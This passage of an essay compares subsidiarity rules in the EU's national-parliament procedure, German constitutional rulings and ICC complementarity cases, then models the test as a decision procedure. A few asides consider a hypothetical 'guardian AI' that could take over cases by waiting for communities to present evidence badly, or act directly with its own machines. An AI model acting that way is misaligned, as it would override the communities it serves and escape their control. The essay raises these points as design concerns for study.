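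The strongest explanation is probably that objecting achieves so little. A single opinion has no formal effect, so it is worth writing only if many other parliaments write one too, and each parliament that stays silent makes the effort less worthwhile for the rest. The European Parliament is concerned that there is little evidence of the Commission significantly changing its proposals because of reasoned opinions. The Commission more or less accepts this in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on Principles of subsidiarity*, suggesting that it may be more efficient for the Council and the European Parliament to take up an objection than for the Commission to formally alter its proposal.

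This also fits the pattern over time. The number of opinions fell from 84 to 21 after the Commission rejected the objections to the prosecutor's office, and from 65 to 52, then 37, then none after it rejected the objections on posted workers. The changes of Commission in 2014 and 2019 explain part of both falls, so the pattern is only suggestive.

### Objections to the policy itself

Many reasoned opinions are about something other than subsidiarity. In all three objections to BEFIT, parliaments claimed that the EU had no power over direct taxation, which is an argument about conferral. The Irish parliament also feared that the plan would shift tax revenue towards large countries. That might be a good reason to oppose the plan, but it does not affect whether states acting separately could achieve its aim.

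The climate laws of 2021 drew a similar mixture of objections. The Swedish parliament doubted that giving households money would reduce emissions. The Czech Senate wanted the EU to recognise nuclear power as sustainable. The Irish parliament kept closer to the question of subsidiarity. It complained that the Commission hadn't supplied enough figures to show why EU action was necessary, and argued that Ireland's own carbon tax would work better than an EU scheme.

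The legal scholars Federico Fabbrini and Katarzyna Granat (2013) criticised the use of the procedure for such complaints in *"Yellow Card, but No Foul"*, their study of Monti II. On their reading, parliaments may use the procedure only to say whether the EU or the states should act. Others must decide whether the EU has the power to act, whether the measure is proportionate and whether it is a good idea. By that standard, most of the objections to Monti II fell outside the procedure, and the proposal complied with subsidiarity.

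Marco Goldoni (2014) defended a wider reading of the procedure in *The Early Warning System and the Monti II Regulation*. Parliaments are political bodies, and he thinks the procedure makes more sense as a way for them to take part in a political argument than as a legal examination. Since a yellow card can't annul anything, letting them state their real objections is less dangerous.

Fabbrini and Granat have the stronger argument about the text, which limits parliaments to subsidiarity objections here, just as it does in court. But Goldoni's reading suits the role of parliaments. A parliament that objects to equal pay for posted workers usually objects to the aim, which Article 5(3) takes for granted. Under the narrow reading, parliaments must therefore either leave out their main objection or present it as a complaint about subsidiarity. Many do the latter, and the Commission can then respond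 on subsidiarity without addressing the main objection.

The Commission often replies this way. When the Hungarian parliament objected in 2024 to EU rules on lobbying for foreign governments, it argued that existing national rules were enough and that nearly half the member states had none. The Commission replied that the issue crossed borders and that different national rules would fragment the single market, but it didn't explain why a country that has decided against regulating such lobbying should have to start.

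### A third chamber, or a distraction?

Cooper (2012) made the most ambitious case for the procedure in *A "Virtual Third Chamber" for the European Union?* Although the national parliaments never sit together as one assembly, Cooper argued that they could jointly do much of what a parliamentary chamber does: influence legislation, represent citizens and debate with the Commission whether the EU should act. They would thus form a virtual third chamber alongside the Council and the European Parliament.

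In *Why the Early Warning Mechanism Does Not Alleviate the Democratic Deficit* (2012), Pieter de Wilde argued that checking proposals for subsidiarity does little to connect voters with European decisions. The work is technical, hardly anybody follows it, and it takes up time that members of parliament could spend questioning their own ministers and arguing about European policy in public.

Monti II was the best evidence for Cooper's idea that national parliaments can act as a virtual chamber. Twelve chambers in different countries read the same short text, talked to one another and reached a common position within eight weeks. But parliaments acted together in this way only three times in the procedure's first seven years and not once in the next nine, which is too rarely to make them much of a chamber, even a virtual one. The yellow card on posted workers also looked less like deliberation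 than like eastern Europe defending its exporters. Defending such interests is legitimate, and real chambers do it constantly, but their votes can decide whether a law passes.

De Wilde's worry about wasted effort is harder to confirm, because most parliaments now spend too little time on reasoned opinions to be distracted much by them. The Danish example supports De Wilde's other claim, that a parliament gains more from controlling its minister. But this works only if the minister has a vote at the higher level. A formal right to object would be one of the few tools available to communities with no vote on a guardian AI's actions.

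Cooper and de Wilde could probably agree on a more modest benefit. The Commission must answer each objection in writing, and the commissioners adopt the answer together and anyone can read it online. Officials who expect awkward questions from the Swedish parliament may therefore question their own proposals more carefully, but only if a bad answer would embarrass them. The record would not show any proposals they dropped as a result, because parliaments send reasoned opinions only on proposals the Commission has made.

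### Proposals for reform

In 2018 a task force led by Frans Timmermans, then a vice-president of the Commission, recommended extending the parliaments' deadline to twelve weeks when the member states next revised the treaties. The task force had members from national parliaments and the Committee of the Regions, but the European Parliament had declined its seats. In the meantime, the task force wanted the Commission to be flexible about the deadline during holidays, which led to the pause over Christmas.

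In 2024, COSAC asked for less time but a lower threshold. It proposed ten weeks, and a yellow card for any kind of proposal at a quarter of the votes, or 14 of the 54. The lower threshold would not have triggered a yellow card in 2024 or 2025, since no proposal drew more than six votes in the first year or four in the second.

On November 27, 2025 the European Parliament adopted its own resolution on the subject by 337 votes to 245, with 12 abstentions. The resolution repeats the call for twelve weeks. It also supports a "green card", which would let national parliaments jointly propose EU action instead of only objecting to it. In 2015 a group of chambers led by Britain's House of Lords tried this informally with a plan on food waste. A green card might well appeal to parliaments that are tired of only objecting, but it would not strengthen subsidiarity, since its main use would be to ask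 the EU for more action.

Two of the resolution's other ideas could matter more. It proposes opening a discussion about a special "subsidiarity court", and it says the Commission should apply a "rebuttable presumption in favour of lower levels of government" when it is unsure which level should act. At present a parliament has to show that a proposal breaches subsidiarity, and it has to recruit eight or so others before the Commission must reconsider. In doubtful cases, the presumption would instead require the Commission to show that the EU should act. This would help parliaments with few staff and no allies, which are currently the worst placed to use the procedure.

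In its follow-up, the Commission says that formal changes to the procedure would require changing the treaties, and that strengthening national parliaments should not make legislation slower or more complicated. It thinks national parliaments would do better to take part earlier, by answering its public consultations while it is still drafting. It also declined the European Parliament's request to repeat the subsidiarity check after negotiators have changed a proposal, because it considers this a job for the legislators who changed it. Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change* reports that the Commission opposes a lower threshold in any case.

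The protocol does fix the eight weeks and the thresholds, and changing it requires all 27 member states to agree and ratify. But it only determines when the Commission must review a proposal. The Commission may also do so with fewer votes, and it has already promised a joint reply at seven. Without changing the protocol, it could promise a full review at seven votes, or agree to treat a well-documented objection from one parliament as seriously as a poorly documented one from nine.

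In February 2016, before Britain's referendum on leaving the EU, the national leaders agreed on a bolder reform, known as the red card. If parliaments with more than 55 per cent of the votes objected within twelve weeks, the Council would drop the proposal unless amendments met their concerns. The agreement lapsed when Britain voted to leave. It would have given parliaments their first real veto, but using it would have taken 30 of today's 54 votes, and no proposal has ever drawn more than 22.

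## Have other courts enforced a rule of acting only where the lower level cannot?

Two courts have enforced such a rule. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has struck down unnecessary national laws, and the International Criminal Court (ICC) has let Libya try a man whom the ICC wanted to try itself. Both courts apply wording about as vague as the EU's "sufficiently" and "better", so the EU's poor record is probably due more to how it drafted and enforces the rule than to the basic idea. The German example is only partly encouraging, because politicians exempted most shared fields of lawmaking from the test within four years of the judges starting to take it seriously.

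### Germany's unused clause

Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, lists many subjects on which both the federation and the states (Länder) may legislate. Article 72(2) sets the condition under which the federation may do so. Rau's *Subsidiarity and Judicial Review in German Federalism* quotes a description of this provision as the "prototype" of subsidiarity as a legal rule.

The original article allowed a federal law only if there was a need for one. A need existed where individual Länder could not regulate a matter effectively, where one Land's rules might harm the others, or where the country's legal and economic unity called for federal legislation. These concerns are much the same as those in Article 5(3), but no court struck down a federal law under the old clause in the 45 years it was in force.

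Germans had never been very attached to the clause. The Allied occupiers had pressed for it, and earlier German constitutions had let the centre take over a shared subject whenever it liked. Most scholars held that the need for a law was a political question. The Constitutional Court largely agreed, and would step in only if the federal legislature abused its discretion. The Court of Justice uses roughly the same lenient standard today, and the standard produced the same result in Germany.

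Critics attacked this approach from the 1960s. By the 1970s some had given up on persuading the judges and were calling for a constitutional amendment, which came in 1994.

### What the 1994 amendment changed

The amendment replaced "need" with the stricter word "necessary" and shortened the list of acceptable reasons. A federal law now had to be necessary for equivalent living conditions across the country, or for legal or economic unity in the national interest. The old clause had aimed at uniform living conditions, whereas equivalent conditions allow schools in Bavaria and Bremen to differ a good deal, provided both are decent.

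It also allowed the Land parliaments and the Bundesrat, the federal chamber in which the Land governments sit, to challenge federal laws in court. Land governments could already do so. The constitution also expressly empowered the judges to decide whether a law met Article 72(2).

This new procedure probably mattered more than the new wording, because it is hard to argue that a question is unsuitable for a court when the constitution sets up a special procedure for asking the court. The phrase "national interest" is imprecise, and some scholars went on arguing that the clause was too vague for judges to apply.

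### How the Constitutional Court applied it

Bavaria brought the first big case, against a federal law of 2000 on the training of geriatric nurses. Each Land had organised its own training, the courses varied widely, and Germany had too few nurses for its growing elderly population. Bavaria argued that differences between Land laws could not justify a federal law, because the Basic Law treats such differences as legitimate. It also won an injunction that kept the law from taking effect while the judges considered it.

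In October 2002 the judges said they would review necessity strictly and would not simply accept the federal legislature's version of the facts. They allowed it some leeway in its predictions, but said they could check how it had made them. They relied mainly on what the 1994 amendment's drafters had wanted, and added that the new procedure would be pointless if the legislature made the final decision.

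The judges then upheld most of the law. They rejected the government's argument about equal living conditions but accepted that economic unity required common training. They struck down the part on nursing assistants, but only because the federation had no power over that occupation, which is a matter of conferral. Rau finds the ruling promising but admits to "a bit of a bitter taste", because the judges set such strict principles and then approved most of the law. The judges also defined the clause's vague terms with other vague terms, such as "considerable disadvantages for the entire economy". *Partikulardifferenz statt Bundesstaat*, by the civil liberties group Humanistische Union, is more hostile and accuses the judges of using the nursing law to change the constitution's direction.

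In July 2004 the German judges annulled a federal law that had created junior professorships, posts in which young academics could teach and do research independently without first writing a second thesis. A sceptic in 2002 could reasonably have predicted that every law would pass the German test, as every law passes the Court of Justice's. The judges held that the federation had exceeded its power to set a framework for universities and had left the Länder too little to decide. They did not object to the posts themselves. Because the case was decided largely on this framework power, it is weaker evidence about the necessity test than the judgments that followed.

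In January 2005 the judges annulled a federal law that required the Länder to keep university study free of tuition fees and to set up official student bodies. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's headnote, *Leitsatz zum Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 26. Januar 2005* (2005), the federation could not impose these rules "at present". The fees under discussion, about €500 a semester, were small next to students' living costs, and the federation hadn't shown that differences between the Länder would do serious harm. "At present" left the federation free to try again if there was later evidence of such harm.

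Seven Länder then introduced fees, but voters disliked them, and all seven had scrapped them by the end of 2014. Students ended up with roughly what the federal law would have given them, but each Land had made the decision itself and could correct its own mistake.

Federal laws could pass the test. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2005) upheld a federal scheme that moves money between health insurers to even out the risks of their members. Some Länder objected to the transfers from west to east, but the judges thought a federal scheme was necessary for equal living conditions and for legal and economic unity.

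### The childcare allowance

In the most instructive judgment, from July 2015, the judges unanimously annulled a federal law that Hamburg had challenged. The 2013 law paid parents €100 a month, later €150, for a child between about one and three, provided they didn't use publicly funded day care. Opponents called it the "stove bonus" because they thought it paid mothers to stay in the kitchen.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *No federal legislative competence for child care allowance* (2015) summarises the court's reasons. The goal of equal living conditions could justify a federal law only if conditions in the Länder had diverged so drastically that they endangered the country's social structure, or were clearly about to. A general wish for uniform rules or for better living conditions everywhere was not enough. Only Bavaria, Saxony and Thuringia paid a similar benefit, but this did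 not leave parents elsewhere significantly worse off.

The judges also compared the arguments for the allowance with how it worked. It could hardly compensate for some Länder having fewer nursery places than others, since parents received it even if they turned down an available place. It could not bring about legal unity either, because the law let the three Länder go on paying their own benefits on top. As for economic unity, nobody could point to considerable damage from the existing differences, and €150 a month was too little to have much effect on whether parents went out to work.

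The last argument was that the allowance formed a package with a law expanding day care, which had a stronger economic justification. The judges replied that each benefit must pass the test by itself unless they are inseparable. Otherwise, the legislature could give itself a power just by linking two measures. In the menthol case, by contrast, the Court of Justice let a directive's trade aim make up for any weakness in its health aim.

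The judges asked what harm came from leaving the matter to the Länder and whether this law would reduce it. Answering did not require them to know more about small children than the government did, and they expressly left open whether the allowance was a good way to give parents more choice. The EU's hypothetical stepladder law would probably fail the German test unless someone could show that differing rules on treads caused real economic damage.

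The political reaction was mild. Parents of almost 460,000 children were receiving the allowance, yet the Social Democrats, who were in the federal government, said they were "delighted" with the ruling, according to The Irish Times' *German court strikes down €150 home childcare allowance*. Bavaria, which supported the allowance, later funded its own.

### The 2006 reform

The necessity test put more than a few education laws at risk for the federal government. Germany's civil and criminal codes also fell under the shared list, as Rau had pointed out, and any amendment to them had to pass the same test. A minister who wanted to modernise contract law might have had to prove that the economy would suffer without the change.

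In 2006 two-thirds majorities in both federal chambers amended the constitution. The necessity test now applies in only ten listed fields, including public welfare, economic law, food and road traffic. Civil law, criminal law, employment law and social insurance are exempt. In return, the Länder gained full control of some subjects, such as prisons and shop opening hours, and the right to depart from federal law in a few others, such as nature conservation.

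The reform also let the Länder ask the Constitutional Court to declare a federal law no longer necessary. If it does, they may replace that law with their own. This comes closer than anything in Article 5 to John Paul II's demand that the state hand a job back.

Taylor (2009), in *Germany*, asked whether subsidiarity was dying a slow death there. The test still had force nine years after the reform, when the court struck down the childcare allowance because public welfare had stayed on the list of subjects the test covered. Part of the reform was sensible. Germany doesn't need to reconsider whether to have a single criminal code every time it amends the code, and Rau had wondered whether a short, clear list of federal subjects would serve subsidiarity better than a test. Still, politicians removed much of the test soon after it began to restrict them, and most Land governments voted for this.

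### Complementarity at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, makes it "complementary" to national courts. Under Article 17, the ICC must turn a case away if a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting it, unless the state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so. It must also generally turn away cases that a state has properly tried, or has properly investigated and decided not to prosecute. If no state has taken up a case, the ICC may proceed without considering whether one could.

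Article 17 has no added-value test, so it doesn't matter whether the ICC would run a better trial. This makes it closer to Pius XI's question of what the lower body "can do" than either the EU treaty or the Basic Law is.

### Kenya

Violence after Kenya's December 2007 election killed more than a thousand people. In March 2011 the ICC summoned six prominent Kenyans, including the deputy prime minister, Uhuru Kenyatta, and another minister, William Ruto. Kenya asked for the cases back, arguing that a new constitution and new judicial structures would soon enable it to hold the trials itself, according to *ICC/KENYA* (2011), a news report on the case. Kenya also said that its police were working upwards from low-level offenders, and that it should only have to show it was investigating people of the same rank as the six.

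The appeals judges rejected this by four votes to one. In the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of the Republic of Kenya* (2011), they held that a state must be investigating the same person for substantially the same conduct. They put the burden of proof on the state and required specific evidence of steps it had taken. Kenya wanted them to presume that a government's statements were accurate, which they called untenable.

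Kenya had filed 29 annexes, but only two related specifically to the suspects. One was a letter, dated two weeks after Kenya's challenge to the ICC, in which the attorney general told the police to investigate all six. The other was a report in which the police admitted that investigators had been "taken by surprise" by every name except Ruto's. The police added that a team was now on the ground, but didn't describe anything it had done. The judges were looking for things like witness interviews, forensic tests, or police reports of when and where officers had visited the crime scenes.

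Judge Anita Ušacka dissented, arguing that her colleagues had set too high a burden and dealt with Kenya too hastily. Jalloh (2012), in *International Decision, International Criminal Court, Judgment on the Appeal*, sympathizes with both sides. Kenya's approach would have let a state keep the ICC out with little more than a promise. But the majority's test left states almost no freedom to choose different suspects or charges, which might discourage the national prosecutions the ICC is supposed to encourage. Jalloh would have liked the judges to do more to support Kenya's reforms and to accept that a case could move between national courts and the ICC as circumstances changed.

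This idea is attractive and fits the Catholic duty to help. But the ICC had good reason to doubt Kenya's promises, because Kenyan prosecutors would have had to charge some of the country's most powerful politicians.

Those politicians fought back. Kenyatta and Ruto won the 2013 election together, Kenya's parliament voted to leave the ICC, and the African Union demanded that no serving head of state have to appear before the court. The ICC's prosecutor dropped the charges against Kenyatta in 2014, saying that the government had withheld evidence. Judges ended Ruto's trial in 2016 amid allegations of interference with witnesses. The ICC had won the dispute over who should act, but it couldn't act effectively without help from the state it had overruled.

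### Two Libyan cases with different results

In 2011 the ICC issued arrest warrants for the Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi, his son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Abdullah Al-Senussi. Muammar Gaddafi died during the revolution, and the new government wanted to try the other two in Libya.

The judges decided the son's case in May 2013. Ban (2014) passed their summary to the UN Security Council in *Letter dated 17 March 2014 from the Secretary-General*. The judges were fairly flexible about what Libya had to investigate. Libya could charge the son with ordinary crimes instead of crimes against humanity, and its investigation didn't have to cover exactly the same killings. Witness interviews, internal police reports and official orders could all count as evidence.

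Libya still failed. Its evidence covered some relevant events, such as the mobilisation of militias and the arrest of journalists, but the judges couldn't tell what the whole case covered, partly because Libyan law kept investigations confidential and prosecutors could disclose only summaries. The judges declined Libya's offer of a fuller look at its files because more evidence of an investigation would not have removed their doubts about Libya's ability to hold a trial.

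These doubts arose because a militia in the town of Zintan was holding Gaddafi, and after 18 months the government still couldn't get him transferred. The government also did not fully control some of its prisons and could not adequately protect witnesses, and lawyers who defended members of the old regime were in danger.

The appeals judges confirmed the result in May 2014 but disagreed about the reason. The ICC (2014) reported that the majority relied on Libya's failure to prove that it was investigating the same case. Judge Sang-Hyun Song thought that Libya had proved this but that it could not get hold of the defendant. Ušacka dissented again. According to International Justice Monitor's *ICC Appeals Chamber Confirms Admissibility of Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi Case* (2014), she argued that states also fight impunity when they investigate crimes other than those the ICC has chosen.

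The judges reached the opposite result in Al-Senussi's case. The government held him in Tripoli and gave them fuller evidence of its investigation, and in October 2013 they ruled that Libya was willing and able to prosecute him. The ICC's *Al-Senussi case* (2014) records that the appeals judges unanimously agreed in July 2014. The court thus found the same country, with the same damaged courts, able to try one man but not the other. This applies the rule more carefully than the Court of Justice did when it refused to let Estonia's particular situation count against an EU law.

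Al-Senussi's own lawyers had appealed, hoping to get him to The Hague. The ICC appeals judges' *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Abdullah Al-Senussi* (2014) explains that an "unwilling" state is generally one that holds a sham trial to protect the suspect. Violating the suspect's rights would not normally make a state "unwilling", unless the violations were so bad that the trial could no longer provide any genuine justice. The Coalition for the ICC's *Al-Senussi admissibility ruling sparks mixed reaction from civil society* reports that some member groups doubted he would get a fair trial.

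A year later a Tripoli court sentenced both men to death, Gaddafi in his absence. Gaddafi's lawyers then tried to use this conviction to end the ICC case, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *ICC Pre-Trial Chamber I rejects Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi’s admissibility challenge*. The appeals judges rejected the attempt in 2020, unanimously according to Diplomat Magazine's *Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi’s case* (2020), but Libya never handed him over. As Al-Senussi's sentence shows, a court that defers to the lower level whenever it can hold a genuine trial will sometimes leave a man to a much worse trial than he could have had elsewhere.

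### How do the three systems compare?

| | EU | Germany | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | States cannot sufficiently achieve the aim, and the EU can do so better | A federal law is necessary for equal living conditions or for legal or economic unity | No state is genuinely investigating or prosecuting the case |
| Who judges | The Court of Justice | The Federal Constitutional Court | The ICC's own judges |
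| Burden of proof | Mostly on the challenger | In practice, largely on the federation | On the state that wants the case |
| Political reaction | Complaints, but no judgment for politicians to reverse | Compliance, then the 2006 amendment | Resistance in Kenya, and no handover of Gaddafi by Libya |

Wording explains some of the difference. The Basic Law fixes the aims that can justify a federal law, while EU legislators can describe their own aim and then pass a test based on it. But "legal unity" could have weakened the test in Germany as much as "harmonisation" has in the EU. German judges prevented this by requiring evidence that the lack of unity caused harm, much as Ćapeta proposes for single market laws. The ICC's question is easier than the one facing German or EU judges because it concerns one suspect and a limited set of events.

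**Who judges** explains less about whether the rule is enforced than critics of the Court of Justice tend to assume. All three courts belong to the higher level. The ICC's judges even decide whether their own institution gets a case, yet they gave up the case against Al-Senussi. The German court was a federal institution throughout the decades when it didn't enforce the rule, and the same court began enforcing it after the constitution required it to. This weakens the argument for a special subsidiarity court in the EU, though it doesn't refute it.

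**The burden of proof** matters more. German judges look for a solid justification in the federal legislature's reasons, while a challenger in the EU has to show that the legislature was plainly wrong. Even in Germany, Rau notes, a factual mistake doesn't invalidate a law if another consideration justifies it.

The ICC puts the burden of proof on the lower level, which is odd for a system that gives states the first right to prosecute. The best defence is that a state knows what is in its police files and can easily produce them. Kenya could have sent a few interview records if it had any. But the same burden was harder on Libya, whose government was barely functioning. It would be worse still with a guardian AI, which might know more about a community's inspectors than the community did and could gain the right to act by waiting for the community to present its evidence badly.

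**The political reaction** to the courts' decisions is the main warning from both comparisons. Germany's politicians obeyed the judgments and then lawfully narrowed the rule, while Kenya's leaders resisted the ICC. The Court of Justice has avoided both reactions, but only by never annulling a measure on subsidiarity grounds. EU governments would find a strict court harder to overrule than German politicians did, because all 27 must agree to change the treaties. That might protect a strict Court of Justice or give the judges a reason to stay cautious.

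### Do the comparisons transfer?

The strongest reason to doubt the German comparison is that the annulled laws were fairly unimportant. The judges struck down federal rules on junior professorships, a national ban on tuition fees and a payment of €150 a month to parents who did not use day care. They never annulled a law the country depended on, and the 2006 reform exempted the criminal code from the test. Many EU laws, by contrast, exist to keep a single market working, which is close to what Germans call economic unity, so a good share of them would probably survive even the German test.

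The levels of government also trust each other more in Germany than in the EU. The Länder share a language, a federal tax system and national political parties, so a federal government that loses a case can usually expect them to act reasonably. EU governments may have less confidence in one another, and judges at the EU's Court of Justice may share their doubts.

These differences make it hard to predict how many EU laws a stricter court would annul. But the childcare judgment shows that a court can apply the rule and give reasons that an ordinary reader can follow and check.

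The ICC is a weak comparison for EU legislation, because deciding who should try one man is very different from deciding who should regulate banks for 450 million people. Its decisions are closer to those of a guardian AI, which would often have to decide about a particular laboratory or threat. A guardian would also need workable definitions of "unable" and "unwilling".

But the ICC holds back partly because it is weak. It has no police force and can't fetch a suspect from a prison in Tripoli. It therefore lost little by giving up the Al-Senussi case, since Libya might well have kept him anyway, as it kept Gaddafi. The German federation, too, depends on the Länder to carry out most of its laws. A powerful guardian AI could send its own machines to the prison or the laboratory, so neither court's record is much evidence of how the rule would work on an authority that doesn't need the lower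 level's help.

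## How could the test be written as a decision procedure?

EU officials and economists have turned subsidiarity into lists of questions, some of which work almost like a flow chart. The lists have improved the reasoning behind EU proposals, but none sets how well the states must do for their own efforts to count as sufficient. A guardian AI could follow a more exact procedure, but it would still need several value judgements that no measurement can supply. The communities should make those judgements before the guardian has a case to decide.

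### The grid and the Commission's guidance

In 2018 the Task Force on Subsidiarity, Proportionality and “Doing Less More Efficiently”, which Frans Timmermans led, found that there was no common guidance on how to assess a draft law for subsidiarity. Each national parliament had its own method. The task force's report, *Active Subsidiarity* (2018), therefore included a model grid for the Commission, the national parliaments, the Council and the European Parliament all to use. Its questions are roughly these:

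1. Which treaty article gives the EU the power to act, and is that power exclusive, shared or merely supporting?
2. Did the Commission consult widely and justify the proposal in detail, with figures where possible?
3. Can the states, acting alone, sufficiently achieve the objectives? Seven sub-questions cover matters such as whether the problem crosses borders, whether it affects all the states or only a few, whether they have the "ability or possibility" to act, and whether they are overstretched.
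4. Can the EU achieve the objectives better? Five sub-questions cover matters such as economies of scale, the benefits of replacing different national rules with more uniform ones, and whether the gains outweigh the lower levels' loss of power.
5. Is the action proportionate? Five more sub-questions cover its scope, its form, its cost, the room it leaves for national decisions and the special circumstances of particular states.

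The grid is a good checklist, and its sub-question about loss of power comes close to the weighing that Davies wanted from judges. But the grid has no rule for turning the answers into a result, so two officials could give the same answers to all seventeen sub-questions about a stepladder law and still disagree about whether the EU should pass it.

The European Commission's *General principles of better regulation* (2023), part of the toolbox its officials use when they prepare laws, is closer to an algorithm:

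1. Is the power exclusive? If so, subsidiarity does not apply.
2. Can the states, acting alone, sufficiently achieve the objectives? If so, officials should abandon or refocus the proposal.
3. Can the EU achieve them better because of the scale or effects of its action? If not, officials should again abandon or refocus it. If so, they must explain the advantages and disadvantages of EU action, and the proposal complies.

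Officials then go through the proportionality questions. The toolbox also lists empty phrases and what to write in their place. For example, instead of claiming that EU action will "level the playing field", officials should give the average cost to a company of applying for another authorisation in every country where it wants to work. They may not rely on differences between national laws alone, which would rule out the crudest argument for the stepladder law. But the issues they must consider at step 3 include the benefits of "a more homogenous policy approach", so officials can still count uniformity as an advantage. The toolbox's own list of issues also leaves out the question about loss of power, although it refers officials to the grid.

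The Commission attaches a completed grid only to important or politically sensitive proposals that have an impact assessment, the study of a proposal's likely effects. It sometimes skips that study, citing urgency. The European Ombudsman (2025) examined three such proposals, on companies' sustainability duties, migrant smuggling and farm policy. In each case the Commission had skipped steps set out in its own rules, such as the impact assessment or the public consultation.

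### How good are the assessments?

Before a proposal reaches the commissioners, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks its draft impact assessment. In 2018 the Board had seven full-time members, three of them from outside the EU institutions, and none had a part in making policy. A proposal generally needs a positive opinion from the Board to go ahead. In the Board's *Impact assessment accompanying the proposal for an Industrial Decarbonisation Accelerator Act*, for example, it gave one draft a negative opinion, and let officials proceed with a version from October 2025 on condition that they revise the report first.

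The Board judges the quality of the report, not whether the EU should act, so a thorough and honest assessment of an unnecessary law could pass. The Board is also part of the Commission, though its members' independence from the policy departments is a partial safeguard.

The best evidence on the results comes from a study by the European Parliament's research service, *Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments* (Anglmayer, Capdevila Penalva and colleagues, 2025). The reviewers marked 143 of the 203 assessments that the Commission published between December 2019 and November 2024, on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The average mark for subsidiarity and proportionality rose from 3.4 in 2020 to 4.0 in 2024, though the 2024 figure covers only six assessments. About 95 per cent of the assessments addressed whether EU action was necessary, and 89 per cent addressed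 its added value, up from 64 per cent in the previous review. The reviewers found less circular reasoning than before and thought the grid had helped, though only 46 per cent of the assessments came with one.

But they also found that only 42 per cent of the assessments quantified a proposal's costs and only 26 per cent its benefits, so claims that the EU would do better often had no numbers to support them. About a third did not offer a fully realistic set of alternatives. Many final versions dealt only partly with the Board's criticisms, and these scored worse than those that dealt with them fully.

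These marks measure how well officials explained their reasoning. The reviewers didn't investigate whether the states could have coped on their own. The sample also includes only assessments of proposals that the Commission later adopted, so it can't show how often officials abandon a proposal because it fails the test. It would be more informative to compare officials' predictions with what happened in fields where the EU stayed out.

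The European Parliament complained in November 2025 that the Commission had not, in practice, kept its 2018 promise to build the grid into its assessments. Parliament welcomed recent efforts to improve the grid but warned against reducing the check to box-ticking.

The European Commission is gradually introducing a further reform. *A simpler, clearer & better enforced EU rulebook* (2026) promises impact assessments for more proposals, clear requirements for urgent procedures, and "stronger subsidiarity". It also promises to prioritise full harmonisation of key parts of the single market, which may work against subsidiarity. A critique in Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that the reform mainly legitimises the Commission's habit of cutting assessments short. It is too early to judge the reform's effects.

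### The economists' test

Ederveen, Gelauff and Pelkmans (2006), in *Assessing subsidiarity*, set out a shorter "functional" test, which Pelkmans had developed:

1. Do spillovers or economies of scale give the states a reason to act in common? If not, leave the matter to them.
2. If so, could they cooperate voluntarily, and would the cooperation be credible? If it would, leave the matter to them.
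3. If it wouldn't, the EU should act. How much of the implementation and enforcement does it need to centralise?

The question about cooperation is a large improvement, because the grid and the Commission's guidance both compare the EU with states "acting alone". One of the paper's examples of economies of scale is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which many European countries support. CERN also shows why the test should ask about cooperation, since those countries run it under their own treaty, outside the EU.

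Cooperation isn't always credible. Ederveen and colleagues expect it to fail when nobody can tell who is keeping to the deal, when a partner can gain a lot by cheating, or when the partners can't or won't punish cheats. Even then, they prefer recommendations over legislation, and laws that leave the details to the states over laws that specify them.

The economists regard subsidiarity as a comparison of costs and benefits, with no built-in preference for the lower level of government. Pius XI, by contrast, thought it unjust to take over work that a smaller group could do. The economists value local control mainly for what it produces, such as policies that fit what people want and governments that voters can hold to account.

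### Oates's theorem and a polluted river

The reasoning behind the functional test goes back to the decentralisation theorem, which the American economist Wallace Oates published in 1972. Suppose a public service affects only the community that receives it, and costs the same whether the community or the centre provides it. Then letting each community choose how much it receives is at least as good as giving every community the same amount, and better unless they all want the same amount.

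Ederveen and colleagues list three assumptions behind the standard model:

- Governments at every level want only the good of their own people, and can design policies without cost or error.
- The centre provides the same level of service everywhere.
- The centre acts as a single planner, not as a parliament of delegates bargaining for their regions.

The theorem depends above all on the assumption that a central government sets the same policy everywhere. Economists defend this assumption by arguing that a central government has difficulty learning what each place wants, and that politics makes it hard to treat one place more generously than another. The assumption would not hold for a guardian AI that could tailor its policy to each community, and much of the economic case for leaving decisions to the communities would no longer apply.

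Suppose a fishing village, a market town and a factory city share a river, and each wants a limit on how much of a chemical its factories may release. The village wants a limit of 2, the town 4 and the city 9. Take each community's loss to be the square of the distance between the limit it gets and the limit it wants. If pollution never left the place that produced it, each community could set its own limit and the total loss would be zero. A uniform limit of 5, the average, would cost

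(5 − 2)² + (5 − 4)² + (5 − 9)² = 9 + 1 + 16 = 26.

Any uniform limit *u* other than 5 would give a total loss of 26 + 3(*u* − 5)², so 26 is the smallest loss possible under a uniform limit here. The loss could be zero only if all three communities wanted the same limit, as the theorem implies.

Now suppose that pollution does travel, and that the spillovers do damage of 40 on the same scale when the communities ignore one another. If the uniform limit would prevent this damage, central action looks justified, because it leads to a loss of 26, while uncoordinated local rules lead to a loss of 40.

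But the communities may be able to deal with the spillovers together. Suppose they could agree to build a treatment plant below the city that would remove the spillovers at a cost of 10, including the cost of negotiating and checking that everyone pays. Each community keeps the limit it wants, so the total cost is 10 and central action is no longer justified. An official who compared central action only with communities acting alone would miss this option, which costs the least.

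We can also calculate from these numbers how reliable an agreement has to be. Let *q* be the chance that it collapses after the communities have paid for it, leaving them with the spillovers as well. The expected cost is then 10 + 40*q*. This is less than the uniform limit's cost of 26 as long as *q* is below 0.4, so an agreement with a one-in-three chance of collapsing would still be better than the uniform limit.

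Several of these figures are not really measurements:

- Squaring the distance treats one large misfit as worse than several small ones. If the loss were simply the distance, the best uniform limit would be 4 instead of 5, which would please the village and annoy the city.
- Counting each person equally, instead of each community, would probably move the limit towards the city.
- Putting the damage at 40 assumes an exchange rate between dead fish and unwelcome rules, and no survey of the river can supply one.
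- The sum gives no weight to self-government itself. If the three communities together valued setting their own limits at 15, central action would cost 41, and even uncoordinated local rules would be slightly better.

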